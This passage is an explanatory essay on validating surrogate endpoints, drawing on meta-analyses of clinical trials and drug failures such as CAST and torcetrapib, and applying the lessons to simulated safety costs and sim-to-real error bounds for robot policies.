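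The reverse pattern, a weak association for individuals and a strong one for treatments, is likely when harm is rare. Suppose every violation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, independently of the others, and the number of violations in a scene follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of chance events. The individual-level R-squared is then exactly 0.001, because whether a given scene ends in injury is a matter of luck. But a policy that halves violations also halves expected injuries, so the trial-level R-squared of the true effects is 1. Buyse and colleagues wanted both figures close to 1 before calling a surrogate valid, and regarded a low individual-level figure as a bad sign even with a perfect trial-level one. That standard is reasonable when sight at six months is the surrogate for sight at a year, but it would reject a good surrogate for rare injuries.

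But a high trial-level figure is suspect when it comes from only a few trials. In *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2008), Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues analysed five schizophrenia trials, using a symptom scale as the surrogate for doctors' overall impression of the patient. Several versions of the calculation gave a trial-level R-squared above 0.96 when each trial was a data point, but most gave between 0.54 and 0.67 when each of the 176 investigators was a data point instead. The individual-level figure was about 0.5, and they concluded that the surrogate was not promising.

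### The surrogate threshold effect

*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a trial-level R-squared of 1 is impossible in practice and that no cut-off below 1 is clearly sufficient. Even in the ovarian cancer data, where the R-squared was 0.94, none of the predicted effects on survival that Buyse and colleagues tabulated for eight hospitals and trials differed significantly from zero.

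In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed a more practical measure, the *surrogate threshold effect*. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint with stated confidence. Statisticians draw a 95% prediction interval around the fitted line and find where the interval's lower edge crosses zero.

Suppose a developer has made ten policy changes in the past and knows, for each one, the cut in simulated cost ($x$, in points) and the reduction in harm (in units of damage). The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept near zero, and the points scatter around it with a residual standard deviation of 4. For a new change, the 95% prediction interval is

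$$0.5x \;\pm\; 2.31 \times 4 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{10} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

The multiplier 2.31 comes from the $t$ distribution with eight degrees of freedom (ten points minus the two fitted parameters). The last fraction is the leverage term, which grows as the new change moves away from the average past change, $\bar{x}$. Without this term, the interval is $0.5x \pm 9.7$. Its lower edge reaches zero at $x \approx 19$, so a new change must cut simulated cost by about 19 points before the developer can predict a real reduction with 95% confidence. For a cut of 12 points, the predicted reduction is 6 units, but the interval runs from about −4 to 16.

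If the ten past cuts were evenly spaced from 2 to 38 points, the leverage term would be negligible near 19 points and the R-squared would be 0.72. That is a correlation of 0.85, but only five of the ten past changes would have passed the threshold. If the past cuts had ranged only from 1 to 10 points, there would be no threshold, because the slope would be so uncertain that the interval would widen faster than the predicted benefit grew.

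Even with unlimited past comparisons, the threshold would fall only to about 16 points, because policies that cut simulated cost equally would still differ in how much they reduced harm. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues distinguish this best possible threshold from the one that a limited set of trials can support. Both assume that the new trial measures its effect on the surrogate without error. A drug trial would have to be infinitely large to meet that assumption, but a simulator can come close to meeting it overnight.

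The residual standard deviation of 4 may also include errors in measuring harm. If those errors alone had a standard deviation of 3, the true effects would have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{16-9} \approx 2.6$ units around the line, and the threshold for the true effect would be 13 or 14 points. A non-zero intercept would shift the threshold too. If changes that did not affect simulated cost tended to raise harm by 3 units, perhaps because many of them involved cheaper sensors, the threshold would rise from 19 to about 25 points.

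### What reviews of cancer trials found

Cancer researchers have run this kind of analysis more often than anyone else, and most of the surrogates they tested have done poorly. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) found 65 trial-level correlations between surrogates and survival in 36 articles.

| Trial-level correlation with survival | Number | Share |
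|---|---|---|
| Low (0.7 or less) | 34 | 52% |
| Medium (between 0.7 and 0.85) | 16 | 25% |
| High (0.85 or more) | 15 | 23% |

Even these figures come from incomplete data. Only five of the articles tried to include unpublished trials, and those five analysed 352 of 684 eligible trials.

Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, uses the same cut-offs but applies them to the confidence interval, so a correlation counts as high only if the whole interval lies at or above 0.85 (Ciani, Cantrell and Davis, 2014, *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors*). By that rule, even the successful breast cancer surrogate would rate as medium, since its interval starts at about 0.82. Ciani and colleagues reviewed 31 meta-analyses covering 1,363 trials of advanced cancers and found generally low associations between survival and either of two measures of time to progression.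 Ten of the 31 reported only an individual-level association.

Later work has not made the evidence for these surrogates much stronger. Shahnam, Hitchen and colleagues, in *Objective response rate and progression-free survival as surrogates for overall survival*, analysed 675 large trials with 350,112 patients. The R-squared for predicting effects on survival was 0.38 for progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 0.10 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, gathered 63 studies of tumour shrinkage in 20 types of cancer and found associations that varied widely, with no clear pattern by cancer type.

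Regulators have relied on surrogates without such evidence. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* found no formal analysis of the surrogate's link with survival for 14 of 25 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs in the United States and 11 of 30 traditional ones. Only 3 of the 55 approvals used a surrogate that correlated highly with survival at the trial level.

### Comparing policies instead of drugs

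For a simulated safety cost, each trial is a comparison of two policies. The effect on the surrogate is their difference in simulated cost, and the effect on the true endpoint is their difference in harm after deployment. Fitting the line tests both steps at once, from simulated cost to real cost and from real cost to harm. If the developer also records real cost, fitting a separate line for each step will show which one is failing.

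Every point needs a fair comparison. Ideally, the developer assigns the two policies at random to similar homes or vehicles over the same period, and counts harm in the same way for both. Comparing this year's robots with last year's would mix the policy's effect with changes in customers and maintenance. When several new policies share one old policy as their baseline, a chance rise in the baseline's harm makes all of them look safer, so the points are not independent. The same problem arises in three-arm drug trials. In *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy*, for example, the control group of each such trial appears in two comparisons.

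The changes must also differ in size. A conventional meta-analysis averages the results of similar trials and works best when they agree, but fitting a line requires points that are spread out, as Burzykowski stresses. Developers usually release a policy only if it looks safer in simulation, so their records will contain few changes that raised simulated cost and perhaps many small improvements.

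The main obstacle is collecting enough data on harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injuries at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 350 injuries under the old policy and 280 under the new one. If the old policy leads to one injury per 10,000 hours of operation, each policy would have to run for about 3.5 million hours, and a responsible developer would withdraw the robot long before then. Ten comparisons would require ten times as many hours. If the observed correlation were 0.9, a developer would need about 85 comparisons to meet the German standard for a high correlation, even if it measured every effect perfectly. Few developers operate on that scale, and those that do have commercial reasons to keep the accident records of both policies private.

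A developer could partly solve this by using broken objects as the true endpoint, since they are far more common than injuries, but the line would then predict only breakages. Another partial solution is to treat each city or warehouse as a separate unit, as Buyse and colleagues did with hospitals. That gives more points, but they all concern the same policy change, so they cannot show what effect a different change would have.

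Developers have one advantage over drug companies, because they can rerun old policies. If they improve the simulator or define a better safety cost, they can recompute the simulated effect of every past change and compare it with the harm data they already have. Medical researchers can test a new surrogate on past trials only if they stored the right blood samples.

### New classes of change

Even a relationship fitted across many trials may not hold for a new kind of treatment. Buyse and colleagues called the assumption that it will a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. In advanced colorectal cancer, according to Buyse, Saad and colleagues, effects on progression-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with a trial-level R-squared of 0.98 when patients had few other drugs available after their cancer progressed. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found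 an R-squared of 0.46. More effective follow-up treatments had become available, so delaying progression no longer extended life as reliably.

The type of drug matters as well. Shahnam and colleagues found an R-squared for progression-free survival of 0.56 among chemotherapy trials and 0.40 among trials of drugs aimed at specific molecules. These were the highest and lowest figures for any treatment type, yet the figure for all trials together was lower still, at 0.38. That can happen when the relationship between the surrogate and overall survival differs by treatment type. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers must validate this surrogate separately for each disease and each intervention.

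Likewise, evidence from one class of change does not validate a simulator's cost for another class. A new training method, a new robot and a new environment each count as a new class. Suppose all ten past changes adjusted how far a small wheeled robot keeps from furniture. A policy from a new training method might avoid more collisions by darting through gaps, which would make the remaining collisions harder. A robot three times as heavy would do more damage in the same number of collisions. In a hospital, the obstacles would include patients on drips. In each case the simulated cost could fall by 25 points, well past the threshold of 19, and the line from the ten past changes would give no sound basis for predicting less harm.

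If changes of several different classes have all fallen on the same line, it is more plausible that the next class will too, which is why Burzykowski recommends validating a surrogate across a range of treatment classes. A developer can check this by leaving out one class at a time, fitting the line to the rest and predicting the results for the class left out. When the lines differ somewhat, models like those in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* allow the relationship to vary between classes. But no model can estimate the line for a class that has no harm data, so the first few changes of a new class need real tests with limited exposure.

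### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Internet companies run many randomised experiments on their products, which gives them the kind of record that robot developers lack. The outcome they care about most is usually slow or insensitive, such as whether users are still subscribed a year later. They call this outcome the *north star* metric and a faster stand-in for it a *proxy* metric.

*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses past experiments to count how often a candidate metric is wrong. The metric may show an effect where there is none, miss a real effect, or point in the wrong direction. For a safety cost, pointing in the wrong direction is the worst error, because developers would release the more harmful policy.

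*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the worse it is at detecting changes in the long-term metric. Robot developers probably face a similar choice between counting near misses, which are frequent, and counting severe simulated crashes, which are rare but closer to injury. They could combine the two measures. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a method for finding the best weighted combination of several proxies using a company's past experiments.

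With only ten past comparisons, such a search could easily mislead. If a developer tried fifty costs that were unrelated to harm and to one another, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them correlated with harm in the right direction with an R-squared above 0.5. Anyone who searches this way needs to test the cost they choose on comparisons that weren't used in the search.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) addresses experiments that measure both a proxy and the north star, but the north star only imprecisely. It derives a weighted average of the two metrics, with weights that depend on how treatment effects on them varied together in past experiments. In simulations, this led to better decisions than relying on either metric alone. By the same logic, a developer with some harm data on a new policy should combine them with the prediction from simulated cost, even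 if the harm data are too sparse to be conclusive alone.

### The probability of a reversal

The line also gives the probability of the surrogate paradox for a new change. In the ten-change example, a policy that cuts simulated cost by 5 points has about a 30% chance of raising harm. The chance falls to about 14% for a cut of 10 points and 2.5% at the threshold of 19. Michael Elliott and colleagues developed a method of this kind for drug trials in 2015. Their method assumes that effects are normally distributed across trials.

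Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, address the harder case where only one past study is available. They fit a curve for each treatment that links the surrogate to the outcome in that study, generate hundreds of altered curves that might hold in a new study, and apply each pair of curves to the surrogate values measured there. They call the share of pairs that imply a harmful effect the *resilience probability*, so a low value is good, despite the name. They used an HIV trial with 830 patients to assess a later one with 352, with a count of immune cells as the surrogate for the amount of virus in the blood, and found a resilience probability of 0.014.

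That figure depends on how far the altered curves may stray from the original, a limit Hsiao and colleagues had to choose. They therefore also report that the risk of a reversal stayed below 10% for moderate departures but not for large ones. A robot developer could use the method to ask how much a new building could differ from the old one before fewer violations might mean more harm.

Researchers who have data from several past studies can use it to estimate the size of the departures. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, tried this on a schizophrenia trial by treating 28 psychiatrists as if each had run a separate study. They held out two psychiatrists and estimated the probability of a reversal for each. The estimate was 0.15 for the one whose patients improved on the surrogate but did worse on the true endpoint,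 and 0.02 for the one whose patients improved on both. The estimates were in the right order, but their standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance. Each psychiatrist had treated only a small number of patients, and a developer with a few accidents per policy would get equally imprecise estimates.

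## Drugs that improved a surrogate and failed patients

Several widely used or promising drugs improved a surrogate but, in large randomised trials, either failed to help patients or killed some of them. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets collected such cases and sorted the possible explanations by cause and effect.

### How a surrogate fails

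The surrogate may not cause the outcome. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so smokers with yellow fingers get more lung cancer than other people, but cleaning their fingers does not protect their lungs.

A surrogate may also be only one of several causes of the harm. High cholesterol contributes to heart attacks, but so do smoking and high blood pressure, which a cholesterol drug doesn't treat. A patient whose cholesterol falls to a healthy level may therefore still have a higher risk of heart attack than a healthy person.

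The drug may also have effects unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate fails. They consider it insidious because nobody expects the effect or looks for it. They cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and older drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%.

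A surrogate can also miss a benefit if the drug works through a pathway the surrogate doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells engulf bacteria without killing them. Researchers expected the drug interferon-γ to restore the killing, and at first planned a placebo-controlled trial just long enough to measure that in the laboratory. They extended the trial before it began. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measurements, so the shorter trial would have led them to discard a good treatment.

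If a surrogate does not cause the outcome, or is only one of many causes, a drug that improves it may help patients little or not at all. The drug makes patients worse only if it also harms them in another way or if the change in the surrogate is itself harmful. The surrogate paradox, in which the surrogate improves but the outcome worsens, usually suggests a side effect.

### Encainide and flecainide

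After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, and many of the deaths were sudden. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic rhythm disturbances. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took one of these drugs, although no trial had tested whether they prevented deaths.

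The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms from their extra beats. Its investigators first tried the drugs on every candidate and kept only those in whom a drug suppressed 80 to 90% of the abnormal rhythm, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. So the surrogate had already improved in every patient later assigned to a drug.

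Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) published the final results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results especially surprising because these patients started with only a moderate risk of such a death.

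Two of the explanations probably apply. The extra beats may be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not help. But the additional deaths must have come from a harmful effect of the drugs themselves. Both drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. This may trigger a fatal rhythm when part of the muscle is short of blood, but the trial did not establish the mechanism.

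Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so these milder events did not reveal the increase in deaths. Doctors could not have noticed it from experience either. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them. A robot developer who tracks minor incidents after release, and relies on customers to notice anything worse, could miss a rise in serious injuries for the same reasons.

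### Torcetrapib

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Neeli and Rader explain in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors* that statins had greatly improved treatment by lowering LDL, the harmful kind, but many patients still had heart attacks, and low HDL was an obvious next target. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The drug improved two surrogates by raising HDL and lowering LDL, and statins had already provided good evidence for LDL. Earlier trials had shown a small rise in blood pressure, but the expected benefit seemed much larger.

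In the ILLUMINATE trial, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues randomly assigned 15,067 high-risk patients to torcetrapib plus a statin or to the statin alone. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007) reports that after a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen 72.1% and their LDL had fallen 24.9%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (confidence interval 14% to 119%). The investigators stopped the trial early, in December 2006.

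Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) argued that aldosterone probably contributed to the deaths because it also damages and inflames blood vessels. Patients with larger changes in their blood salts did die more often, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises in blood pressure died less often than those with smaller ones. Neither comparison establishes the cause, because the trial did not randomly assign patients to larger or smaller changes. Barter and colleagues reached no conclusion about the mechanism and could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

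Dalcetrapib, a later drug of the same type, helps to separate the explanations. It raised HDL less than torcetrapib did and had no clear effect on cardiovascular events. The lack of a clear effect is what we would expect if HDL does little to prevent heart attacks and torcetrapib's harm came mostly from its own side effects.

### Fluoride for osteoporosis

Women lose bone after menopause, and those with less dense bones have more fractures. Sodium fluoride stimulates the body to build bone. Studies without a comparison group suggested that it also reduced spinal fractures, as Kleerekoper noted when reporting a later trial of 84 women. Many doctors prescribed it for osteoporosis even though the FDA had not approved it for that use.

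Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues ran a four-year trial, which they later revisited in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*. They randomly assigned 202 women with previous spinal fractures to fluoride or placebo, and gave everyone calcium. Fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, against 24 on placebo, which was a statistically significant difference.

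Riggs and colleagues concluded that fluoride had made the bones brittle. A density scan measures only how much mineral a bone contains, so it could not detect that the drug had made the bone's structure weaker. The change in density also depended on where they measured it. In the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone, density fell by about 4%.

Whether fluoride strengthens or weakens bone may depend heavily on its dose and form. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000), in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, pooled the trials and found no reduction in spinal fractures, and more fractures elsewhere as the dose increased. But *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that a slow-release version, which kept fluoride in the bone below toxic levels, prevented 70 to 80% of spinal fractures. If that is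 right, similar gains in bone density can accompany either stronger or weaker bones.

### Venetoclax

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the bone marrow. HMP Global Learning Network's *Adding Venetoclax to Bortezomib and Dexamethasone Improves PFS in Patients* explains that myeloma cells often contain large amounts of BCL-2, a protein that keeps them alive, and that venetoclax kills them by blocking it. The FDA had already approved the drug for other uses. The main surrogate in myeloma was progression-free survival, which looks like a safe choice because it counts deaths as well as relapses.

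The BELLINI trial randomly assigned 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment to venetoclax (194 patients) or placebo (97), both added to two standard drugs. In the interim results, given in an FDA (2019) safety warning, median progression-free survival was 22.4 months on venetoclax and 11.5 on placebo. Sensitive tests found no remaining cancer in 13.4% of patients on venetoclax and 1.0% on placebo. But 41 patients on venetoclax (21%) had died, compared with 11 on placebo (11%), and the estimated death rate was about twice as high on venetoclax. The FDA stopped the trial from enrolling new patients.

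Infections accounted for much of the difference. The ASCO Post's *Venetoclax Added to Bortezomib Plus Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma* reports eight fatal infections on venetoclax and none on placebo, although serious infections were about equally common (28% and 27%). So the drug probably harmed patients other than through their cancer, and even counting serious infections would not have revealed this harm.

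The final results are less alarming. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025) report in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* that, after a median follow-up of almost four years, the estimated death rate was 19% higher on venetoclax, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 77% higher. The trial therefore does not show that venetoclax shortens life overall. But although venetoclax doubled the median time to progression or death, it had still not produced a survival benefit, and Kumar and colleagues advise against using it in the general population of such patients. Patients whose cancer cells carry a particular genetic change, or have high levels of BCL-2, seemed to do better, so the drug may benefit some patients despite the average result.

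The surrogate counted deaths, but it still improved because venetoclax delayed more relapses than it added deaths. In the same way, a drop in minor bumps can hide a rise in injuries in a robot's safety cost.

### Surrogates that held up

HIV researchers had one surrogate that failed and another that succeeded. They first relied on the CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 major trials. The drug being tested significantly improved the CD4 count in seven of the eight trials where it delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where it did not. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people without symptoms, starting zidovudine immediately slowed the loss of CD4 cells compared with waiting for symptoms. After three years, 95 people in the immediate group had died, compared with 76 in the group that waited.

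Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was a much better surrogate. Fleming and DeMets doubted it in 1996 because the new protease inhibitors produced large reductions that seemed not to last. The following year, ACTG 320, a trial of 1,156 patients, compared two older drugs with the same two plus the protease inhibitor indinavir. Adding indinavir cut the rate of AIDS or death from 11% to 6%, and the changes in viral load matched the clinical results. Pooled analyses of other trials also linked greater suppression of the virus to slower disease, and the FDA came to accept lasting suppression as grounds for full approval. The biology supported this too, since HIV causes the disease and these drugs stop it from multiplying. Doctors still had to check for side effects separately.

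Cholesterol became a better surrogate with the arrival of statins. Unlike the 50 trials of earlier treatments, a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 patients with heart disease found that simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. Fleming and DeMets likewise considered blood pressure a reliable surrogate when the treatment was low-dose diuretics, because long trials had shown fewer strokes and deaths, but they warned against assuming the same for newer drugs. In both cases, the evidence for the surrogate came from trials that had measured patient outcomes for the same kind of treatment.

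### The cost of waiting

Requiring such trials before approval can also lead to deaths, because a patient with advanced cancer may die during the years it takes to show that a new drug extends survival. The FDA therefore created accelerated approval in 1992. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate must be known to predict benefit for full approval, but need only be "reasonably likely" to do so for accelerated approval. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, reached some patients early this way.

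Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020, each for one use of a cancer drug. They estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received a drug early and together gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. That is an average of about five months each, a large benefit by the standards of cancer treatment.

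Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life gained, while 41 produced no gain and four shortened lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures come from a model that applied survival results from trials to everyone who took the drugs and assumed no gain where survival data did not exist. They are still a strong argument for early access when a drug has a realistic chance of a large benefit and existing treatments are poor.

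The same reasoning can apply to a driving policy that looks safer in simulation, because every month of delay leaves the old policy on the road. The reasoning is weaker for a household robot, since a family waiting for one faces no comparable danger.

### How often later trials confirmed the benefit

The answer depends on whether confirmation means regular approval or evidence of longer survival. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 of the 90 approvals (57%) to regular ones, companies had withdrawn 16, and 23 were still waiting for results. But only 27 of the 90 (30%) had evidence of longer survival. Naci and colleagues found such evidence for 25 of the 51 converted approvals. Of the 90, another 30 had evidence against a survival benefit, and the effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 33.

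Other recent studies give broadly similar results:

| Study | Approvals examined | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* | 46 granted in 2013–2017, followed for over five years | 20 improved survival or quality of life, 19 did not, and 7 had no results yet |
| Tibau and colleagues | 77 converted to regular approval in 1992–2021 | 25 had shown longer survival at conversion, and 7 more did so later |

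*Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) followed drugs for a median of five years after the FDA converted their accelerated approvals to regular ones. Drugs that had not shown a survival benefit by conversion seldom showed one afterwards. They may still be useful, because a trial may be too small to detect a modest gain, or patients on the comparison treatment may switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides its effect on survival. But in many cases the confirmatory trial replaced one surrogate with another. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that progression-free survival supported 44% of 48 conversions and overall survival supported 40%.

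Withdrawal of an accelerated approval is slow. By August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 such approvals for cancer drugs in the United States, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Withdrawal took an average of five years for the 23 that rested on trials without a comparison group. Of the 67 approvals that still needed confirmation, 18 had passed their deadlines.

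### Current FDA rules

Some companies had not finalised a plan for the confirmatory trial or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval, according to the law firm Crowell in *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that the trial be under way before approval or by a set date afterwards. The FDA must also specify conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and other milestones, by the day it approves the drug. It can withdraw the drug if the trial fails to show a benefit or the company does not pursue the trial diligently. The FDA will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible, according to *Accelerated approval* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

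In January 2025 the FDA published a draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, on how it would use this power. The factors include the trial's target completion date and whether approval would make it harder to recruit and keep participants, who might prefer to get the drug from their own doctor. The draft is not binding. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025), expected the FDA to follow the draft's principles in practice but was unsure whether the new administration would keep them. The power comes from the law and does not depend on the draft, and in May Clinical Leader (2026) described it as part of the current requirements.

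Accelerated approval, which requires the company to keep testing the drug, accounts for a minority of the cancer approvals that rely on surrogates. A July 2026 study, described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, found that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence.

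### Unmeasured pathways in robots

A robot policy can also do harm in a way that its safety cost doesn't measure. For example, a new policy might avoid collisions by stopping whenever a person comes near. The robot could then stop at the top of a dark staircase, where somebody trips over it. If the developer penalises only collisions that the robot causes by moving, the safety cost stays at zero even when the simulator includes the stairs and the person.

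One partial remedy from drug trials is to count every death, whatever its apparent cause. CAST would have been less convincing if its investigators had counted only the deaths they expected the drugs to prevent. A developer could similarly record every injury and breakage, including those with no obvious link to the robot, and compare homes with the new policy to homes with the old one. Unrelated accidents would add noise, so the comparison would need more homes, but nobody would have to guess in advance how the policy might cause harm.

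The comparison with drugs is limited because doctors measure a drug's surrogate in real patients. Torcetrapib raised patients' HDL by 72%, whereas a system that has fewer collisions in simulation may not have fewer in a real house.

A patient's body also contains every pathway by which a drug can act, whether or not researchers know about it. Torcetrapib raised aldosterone in patients, which blood tests could detect, and the deaths would have shown up even without the tests. A simulator contains only the pathways that its developers built or that its model learned from data.

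## How errors in simulated physics change the real cost

If a simulator contains every relevant object and counts the right events, and only its physics differs from reality, the simulated cost predicts the real cost well as long as the physics errors are small and have little chance to build up.

### How one-step errors build up

A robot drives along a corridor, and at each step the real robot drifts 1 mm further left than the simulated one. After 100 steps it is 10 cm off course, and it hits a door frame that the simulated robot cleared by 5 cm. A policy that uses measurements of the walls could correct the drift, so errors do not always accumulate. The mathematical results below describe the worst case when nothing corrects them.

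One way to measure the error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for one step, it is at most $H\varepsilon$ after $H$ steps, and never more than 1. With an error of 0.1% per step, the bound is 10% after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it reaches 100%, the largest distance possible, so it no longer limits the error.

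The effect on total cost can grow faster still. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, costs matter over an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the classic bound, called the simulation lemma, grows with the square of this horizon. Errors have about 100 steps in which to push the robot into the wrong state, and each wrong state can affect the cost for another 100 or so. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the lemma limits the difference between real and simulated cost to

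$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 99, which is nearly useless because the total cost can't exceed 100 anyway. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classic proof counts some of the error more than once. Their corrected bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

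or 49.7 with the same numbers. They also prove that no smaller bound is possible, using an example that translates easily to robots. In simulation the robot never collides with anything. In reality it has a 1% chance at each step of getting wedged against a door frame, where it records a collision at every step from then on. Its simulated cost is 0 and its real cost is 49.7.

The simulator can also get the starting positions wrong. In a version of the bound that Tangri and Calliess (2026) use in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, a 1% mismatch in where runs begin can raise the real cost by up to 1. That is far less than the same error in the dynamics can add, because a starting error occurs only once per run.

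### A bound based on distance

Total variation treats a near miss as a complete miss. If the simulator always puts the robot 1 mm from where it really ends up, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though the error hardly matters. As and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the predicted and real next states are. Their bound is

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{p_\xi}(\pi)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim q_\xi}\!\left[\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, D_W(p_\xi, p^\star)(s,a)\right].$$

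- $C_{p^\star}(\pi)$ is the real cost of the policy $\pi$, where $p^\star$ stands for the real dynamics.
- $\xi$ is a set of physical settings, such as friction and mass, and $p_\xi$ is the simulator with those settings. $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ averages over the simulators that the developer uses, so the first term on the right is the average simulated cost.
- $q_\xi$ describes how often the policy visits each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ in simulator $p_\xi$, with later visits counting for less. A simulator that models ice badly does no damage to the bound if the robot never goes on ice.
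- $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulator's predicted next states to match the real ones.
- $L_C$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the expected future real cost can change when the state changes by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_C = 1$ and a distance of 0.01 everywhere, the second term is $0.99 \times 1 \times 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.99$. A policy with a simulated cost of 4.5 would meet a limit of 5 in simulation, but its real cost could be as high as 5.49.

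The proof also works in the other direction, so the real cost cannot be more than 0.99 below the simulated cost. This helps rank policies. If two policies each have an error term of 0.99 and their simulated costs are 3 and 6, the first must have the lower real cost. If the simulated costs differ by less than 1.98, the order could reverse.

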